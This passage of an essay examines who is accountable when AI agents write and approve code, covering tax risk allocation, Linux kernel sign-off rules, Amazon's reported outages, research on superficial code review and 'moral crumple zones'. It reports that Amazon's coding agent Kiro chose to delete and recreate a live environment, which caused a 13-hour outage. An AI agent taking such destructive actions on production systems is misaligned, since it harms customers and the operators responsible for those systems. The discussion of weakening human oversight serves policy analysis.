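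Latif (2025) argues in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda* that the UN should go further and write new rules for AI on when a country may tax a business and how much of the profit it may tax. The rules would account for the role of data and how corporate groups spread AI work across countries. Developing countries that supply data or customers but few decision-makers could gain, but they would need the agreement of countries that might lose tax revenue. The need for such agreement also made Pillar One difficult.

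### Using the tax file in a dispute about fault

The company that controls a risk for tax purposes may not be the one legally responsible when software fails. The risk-control tests allocate income and losses for tax purposes, and no court appears to have used them to assign fault for a software failure. The American employees might control the risk and take every sensible precaution, yet a release could still fail. They would not have been negligent, but the loss might still be allocated to their employer for tax purposes. Wherever the profit is allocated, an injured customer can still sue the company that made the contract or acted carelessly, and each group company is responsible for its own tax return.

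To defend its division of profit, a group has to describe who understands the risk of software failure, who reviews the AI's performance and who can change its powers. A customer who sues for negligence wants to know the same things and may rely on the same evidence. If the group's tax file says that the Irish director studies the failure reports every week, the customer's lawyers could ask why the director let a faulty release continue.

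A court would have reason to be wary of such a file, because the group wrote it to support a tax position and may have exaggerated the director's role. Settings histories, failure reports and messages from the time would be better evidence of who decided. They could also weaken the group's position in either dispute. If the messages show that the director always did what the two Americans recommended without reading the reports, the director may have a stronger defence to the negligence claim, but the group will find it harder to keep the $20 million in Ireland.

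## Whether requiring a human signature restores responsibility

If no person has read a change, customers cannot point to an employee who carelessly approved it, and prosecutors may find nobody who knew about the fault. An obvious remedy is to require a person to sign for every change. The Linux kernel project has such a rule for AI-written code. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had one too, which Amazon denies. The rule always identifies a signer, but that person may not have been able to prevent the harm.

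### What a signature on Linux code certifies

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel by e-mailing it to the people who maintain that part of the code. The submitter ends the description with a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and e-mail address. By adding this line, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the project introduced in 2004 after the software company SCO sued IBM for allegedly putting SCO's code into Linux.

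The certificate reflects that history. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the submitter must be able to certify one of three things:

- They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence.
- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a licence allowing them to submit it.
- Another person who made the same certification gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

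They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. The certificate does not cover whether the code works, so an author can honestly sign a change that crashes the computers it runs on. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own "Signed-off-by" lines, which together show the route it took into the kernel.

A separate line, "Reviewed-by", concerns quality. A reviewer who offers it states that they have carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and are satisfied with the response. They also state that they believe the change is worthwhile and has no known issues that would be reasons to leave it out. They do not guarantee that it will work, and the Linux kernel documentation calls the line "a statement of opinion". If the author later changes the code substantially, the line may no longer apply, and the author should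 remove it.

The Linux kernel's 2026 policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, also requires people who submit AI-written code to review all of it. They must make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by" lines, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but a person must submit it.

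The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks submitters to disclose which tools they used and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, to include the prompts. Submitters must understand everything they send and be able to defend it. If they cannot, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

The old certificate fits AI-written code imperfectly. A submitter cannot use the third option for code that came straight from an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and cannot certify it. Under the other two options, a developer who typed a one-sentence prompt and changed nothing may find it hard to say that they created the code in part, or to know what earlier work it builds on.

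"Full responsibility" probably carries less legal weight than the phrase suggests. The kernel's licence disclaims warranties, so a company whose servers crash would struggle to recover its losses from whoever signed the change. In practice, maintainers can enforce responsibility by questioning the submitter and refusing further work from someone who cannot answer.

The ban applies to the submitter's line, so it does not guarantee that a second person reads the code. If the billing company had adopted the same ban, the developer would have had to read the agent's code and sign for it, but the AI reviewer could still have been the only approver.

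### What Amazon changed after its outages

In mid-December 2025 a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending failed for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The Stack reported that a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

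Amazon instead blamed "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It stressed that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can delete a live system only if somebody has given it that access. Amazon added safeguards anyway, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems).

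The Financial Times had linked at least two cloud outages to Amazon's AI tools, according to GeekWire. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". The newspaper later reported a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing" service.

Larger failures followed in Amazon's online shop. On March 2, 2026, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders as a result. Three days later, it reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage of nearly six hours, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

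The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the shop's outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, reportedly wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting and that the newspaper had seen both versions.

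Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error do more damage than they should have. It also said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

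Public evidence does not show whether the rule ever existed. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice in one part of the business. Some commentary treats the rule as fact anyway. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, states that Amazon introduced additional senior reviews for AI-assisted changes.

The evidence is better for a temporary rule that applied whether or not engineers used AI. According to internal documents reported by several outlets, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Canadian Occupational Safety reported that engineers changing these systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. A reset that began in March would have ended around June. The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial, because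 the extra approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing.

A rule that covers every change to the payment system is also more practical than one that covers only AI-assisted changes, because it doesn't depend on engineers admitting that they had help. They have a reason not to admit it if doing so means waiting for a senior colleague. The engineer who followed the tool's bad advice did not use AI-written code, so the change might have looked like ordinary human work.

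Amazon's later statements also give little support to requiring a signature on every AI-assisted change. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for Amazon's engineers that puts the outcome ahead of the choice of tools.

### How closely approvers look

A signature rule assumes that signers examine what they sign. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, tested this on pull requests from five large software projects. They found that 64.7% had reviews without comments, close to the 62% of approvals without text in Reviewsaur's later count. Because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add, they also judged a set of reviews by hand. Reviews without comments were 3.5 times as likely to be superficial as those with comments.

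In pull requests without review comments, authors also tended to make more commits after the approval. The approver's name can then end up on code that did not exist when they approved the change, even if they had read every line up to that point. Companies can prevent this by making approvals lapse when the code changes, which GitHub allows.

But Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the related issues, a possible sign that a fix had failed. Reviewers may save their comments for difficult changes, in which case quickly approving an easy one does little harm. Reopened issues are also a crude measure because they miss faults that nobody has noticed. Doğan summarises research that does link participation in review to quality. In three open-source projects, changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release,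 and a study of 3,126 GitHub projects found fewer later problems where more people took part in review. These are correlations, and well-run projects may also have other practices that reduce defects.

Studies have reached conflicting results on whether people review AI-written code less closely than human-written code. Starting from an AI review can also change where people look. In one experiment, reviewers given a chatbot's review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and looked mostly at the places it had pointed out, while reviewers who started without one commented on more varied parts of the code. A person who signs after reading an AI review may therefore miss the same faults the AI missed.

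Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, expects people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions to pay less attention over time. He says they do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. This is an expert's opinion, and his employer would benefit from needing fewer approvals, but it is consistent with the record of approvals without comments.

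None of these studies measured the effect of requiring a named person to sign for AI-written changes. They give little reason to assume that signers will read carefully just because a rule requires their signatures.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger of rules that require a human signature. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

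One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close it, whether or not it had closed. Operators who trusted the panel made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. An engineer who sees passing tests and an AI reviewer's "low risk" label is in a similar position if the label shows only that the AI found no fault.

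The person blamed can face criminal charges. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety operator behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the operator had been looking at a phone and could probably have braked in time. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

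Critics saw a similar problem in Amazon's explanations. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, compared its response to the December outage to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning", arguing that peer review needs the kind of staff Amazon had been laying off. Amazon described both incidents as user error, but it did not leave all the blame with the engineers. It admitted that its systems had let the March error spread too far, and it changed its safeguards. It disputes that job cuts caused more outages.

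Defenders of signature rules can reply that people who will be blamed for a faulty change have a reason to refuse to sign. In focus groups run by Alami and colleagues, one developer felt "on the line" after approving a coworker's change. The kernel's maintainers can reject code that its submitter cannot explain, and nobody can rush them. If signers have that freedom, the threat of blame may prevent faults. Instructions to an AI agent cannot easily replace that threat because, as Brandwine points out, agents do not fear losing their jobs or going to prison as people do.

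How well this reply works depends on the signer's workload. Suppose a senior engineer must sign 40 AI-assisted changes a day. Even with no other work, an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. If one change in 1,000 causes a serious outage, an engineer who signs everything will approve one of these about every 25 working days. The engineer therefore has a strong reason to be careful, but 12 minutes may not be enough to find the dangerous change. It would be sensible to sign fewer changes. If the engineer's manager does not allow that, the engineer is responsible for the changes without controlling how much time there is to check them.

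The signature would still help some claimants. If an engineer had carelessly approved the billing change, the company could be vicariously liable, and a customer suing in negligence would no longer have to trace the fault back to when the manager changed the settings. The customer would still face the other obstacles, including the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. The signature would help a prosecutor less, because an engineer who signed without reading the change would not have known about the double charge either.

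A company that requires human signatures but doesn't give reviewers time to check the changes can therefore make its position worse. Its policy would be evidence that the company thought human review necessary, and its logs might record an approval within seconds of the request.

### Three alternatives to signing every change

A useful rule should identify people who can explain what happened, make sure somebody faces consequences, and give the job of preventing harm to those who can do it. The table compares requiring a signature on every change with three alternatives.

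| Rule | Who can explain? | Who faces consequences? | Who could prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs every AI-assisted change | The signer, if they read it | The signer and often the employer | The signer, given enough time and the power to refuse |
| A person signs only high-risk changes | The signer, or whoever classified the change as low risk | The signer or the author of the classification | The signer for high-risk changes; the rule's author for the rest |
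| A named person owns the approval rule | The owner, for the rule but not for each line of code | The owner and often the employer | The owner, by limiting or switching off the AI reviewer |
| The company tests the AI as a control and pays for its failures | Whoever designed and ran the tests | The company | The company, through better tests, limits and suppliers |

Companies can scale sign-off to risk, so that senior engineers review only high-risk changes. Amazon's reset worked roughly this way, and Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers' experience. The main benefit is more time for each review. If only four of the senior engineer's 40 daily changes are high risk, the engineer has up to two hours for each. Refusing one also delays much less work.

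A signature requirement is weaker if an AI system decides which changes need one, because the system can misclassify a dangerous change and no signer will see it. At the 7% error rate that Vercel found for data-integrity changes, 70 out of 1,000 would go unread unless another rule caught them. A fixed list of protected files is safer for code that the company already knows is important, and it would certainly have included the billing module. But it would miss harmful changes to files that nobody thought to list.

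Under this rule, a person would have read the faulty billing change and might well have noticed that it charged customers for two plans over the same days. The problem with the new status code would have been harder to spot, because the code looked correct in the billing module and caused trouble only in the accounting system. A signature from someone who knew only one of the two systems would not have solved that problem.

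Brandwine's proposal, "accountability end to end", is close to giving the approval rule a named owner. According to The Next Web, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and logs record which person it acted for. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is still responsible, even if they did not approve the script. The Next Web reports that IBM also wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that merely keeping a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

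In the billing example, tracing each agent to a person would give two names, the developer who set the coding agent its task and the manager who let the AI reviewer approve changes. The log already contained both names, but only as a record of what they had clicked. An appointed owner would have accepted the job beforehand, knowing that it involved duties such as deciding which files the reviewer may approve, testing the reviewer after updates and investigating its mistakes. Britain's rules for senior managers in finance work similarly. The company could fairly discipline an owner who never tested the reviewer, but not one who tested it properly and could not have foreseen the fault.

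An owner cannot explain why the agent wrote a particular line, and the agent's explanation may not be reliable. Owners can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If the billing manager could switch the AI reviewer on but needed a vice-president's permission to slow down releases, the vice-president would be the better owner.

**Under a tested control with company liability,** the company accepts that no person will read most changes. It tests the AI reviewer with planted faults, checks that deployment worked (which Knight Capital failed to do) and pays for the harm that gets through. The argument for this is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. An engineer can read changes more slowly, but only the company can buy a second AI reviewer, delay a release to most customers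 or hire more staff.

Suppose undetected faults cost customers $600,000 a year, and tests costing $200,000 would halve that. A company that must compensate its customers saves a net $100,000 by testing. If the customers bear the losses, the company saves $200,000 by skipping the tests, at least until customers start to leave.

Contract law already produces this result for refunds to the overcharged customers. For other losses, a company could promise compensation in its contracts. Strangers harmed in ways that product liability law does not cover would generally still have to prove fault unless legislators changed the rules.

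Compensation does not solve every problem. A very large company may treat it as a routine expense, and a small, uninsured one may go bankrupt before paying. Compensation also does not replace explaining a decision or signing a tax return. The executives who certify the accounts still need to find out whether the AI reviewer works, and its test results would be better evidence than thousands of approvals without comments.

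These rules can be combined. The billing company could require an engineer who knows both the billing and accounting systems to approve changes to billing files, and make the head of engineering the owner of the rule for all other changes. It could also promise customers that it will correct wrong invoices at its own expense, without asking them to prove who was at fault. Signers would need time to review changes and a written right to refuse them, and the company should record refusals as well as approvals. If a signer has approved thousands of changes and never refused one, the owner should investigate why, though the code may be unusually good.
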